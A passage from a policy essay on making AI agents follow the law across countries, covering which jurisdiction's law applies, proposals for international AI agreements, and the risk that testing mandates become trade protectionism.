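Applying the law of the place of effect protects those people best, but it requires the agent to know where they are and what the law there requires. Suppose J's agent sends 50,000 messages a month and identifies the right country 98% of the time. It will apply the wrong law to 1,000 messages a month. If the difference in law matters in one case in ten, 100 of those messages will be unlawful, whereas the earlier hypothetical standard of one violation per 100,000 tasks would allow an average of 0.5 a month. A mandate should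 therefore let the agent rely on an address that J has taken reasonable care to check.

Choosing the strictest law solves some conflicts but not all. If all three countries claimed authority over the letter, the agent could satisfy them by not sending it. But J cannot both keep the messages for Canada and delete them for France, so one of the two governments has to give way. France might, for instance, accept a sealed copy that J could open only on a court's order.

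For a law-following mandate, the best default is probably to apply the law of the place of effect to what the agent does to people, and the law of the deployer's seat to J's internal records. French law would then forbid the letter, while Canadian law would decide how long J keeps its logs. The drawback is that the man in France would lose his right to have the messages deleted, but without the logs he might be unable to prove that the agent had wronged him.

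H could face a conflict of its own if the French regulator wants a copy of the agent to repeat the conversation thousands of times. Under the draft, H would probably need a Chinese licence to hand over the model if it contains restricted technology. The regulator could avoid the problem by testing the agent through an API while the model stays in Singapore. With Singapore's permission, an independent expert could visit the data centre to check that the regulator was testing the version J had used and that H had not substituted a better-behaved one.

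### The case for an agreement

Most of these problems would be easier to solve if governments cooperated. They could help each other deliver legal papers and preserve evidence, accept the results of tests done in another country, and collect each other's penalties. A first agreement could be limited to crimes such as fraud, extortion and breaking into computers, which nearly all governments already prohibit, so they would not have to agree on every law that an agent must follow.

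The UK is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which Britain will pursue when it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
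- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The UK's AI Security Institute will publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

The second and third aims would directly help to enforce a mandate, because regulators abroad could learn about faults and rely on outside tests. The first is less useful as it stands, because its goal in the official wording is AI that "does what we want", and an AI henchman does what its principal wants. To cover law-following, the Compact would have to state that an agent should refuse some of its user's requests.

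Agreement will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, China's ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. The United States and China have a narrower arrangement. AsiaOne reports that in September they set up a dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents involving advanced AI. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the notification mechanism is for incidents that could threaten national security. It might help trace an agent that attacked a power company, but neither government would use it for a minor offence such as a false rent demand.

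Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger domestic oversight. Waiting could help a company like J, which would face fewer conflicts if countries wrote their laws to a common standard. But international principles alone would not let a British regulator fine anyone or demand a document. A country does not need to wait for the G20 to require foreign developers to appoint a representative and make local deployers answer for their agents, and it can adjust the details later.

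### The charge of protectionism

Foreign developers may suspect that a law-following mandate is meant to keep them out. A government could write a test that suits its own companies, offer it only in the local language, or take a year to assess foreign agents and a month to assess domestic ones. A mandate written in good faith could also keep some developers out. Suppose a start-up wants to sell an agent in 30 countries, where a test costs €50,000 and a representative in each country costs €5,000. If every country requires its own test, the start-up pays €1.65 million, which a large competitor could afford but the start-up might not. If they all accept one test, it pays €200,000.

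In a July statement translated by Sinocism (2026), China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "weaponizing" technology and trade issues. The ministry was objecting to possible sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly training their models on the output of American ones. It was not discussing rules for how agents behave, but it would probably make the same complaint if Chinese agents kept failing an American test. China describes its own draft export controls as routine and not directed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*.

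Trade law gives only limited protection against a trade barrier disguised as regulation. World Trade Organization rules prohibit technical regulations on goods from restricting trade more than is necessary to achieve a legitimate aim. But an agent that customers use over the internet is more likely to count as a service, and the equivalent rules for services are weaker.

The content of the law can cause a more serious dispute than the cost of the test. A government that bans criticism of its leaders could require every foreign agent to enforce the ban, and call this a law-following mandate. If a mandate applies only where an agent's actions take effect, the government could demand obedience only when the agent deals with people in its territory. Developers might still have to choose between helping to censor those people and withdrawing from the country. This is another reason to limit an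 international agreement to a short list of serious crimes.

A legislature can make its mandate harder to challenge by publishing the test and applying the same pass mark and deadlines to everyone. It could accept results from any competent foreign laboratory and repeat a sample of the tests itself. If foreign agents still failed more often than domestic ones, other governments could use the published results to judge whether the agents or the test were at fault.
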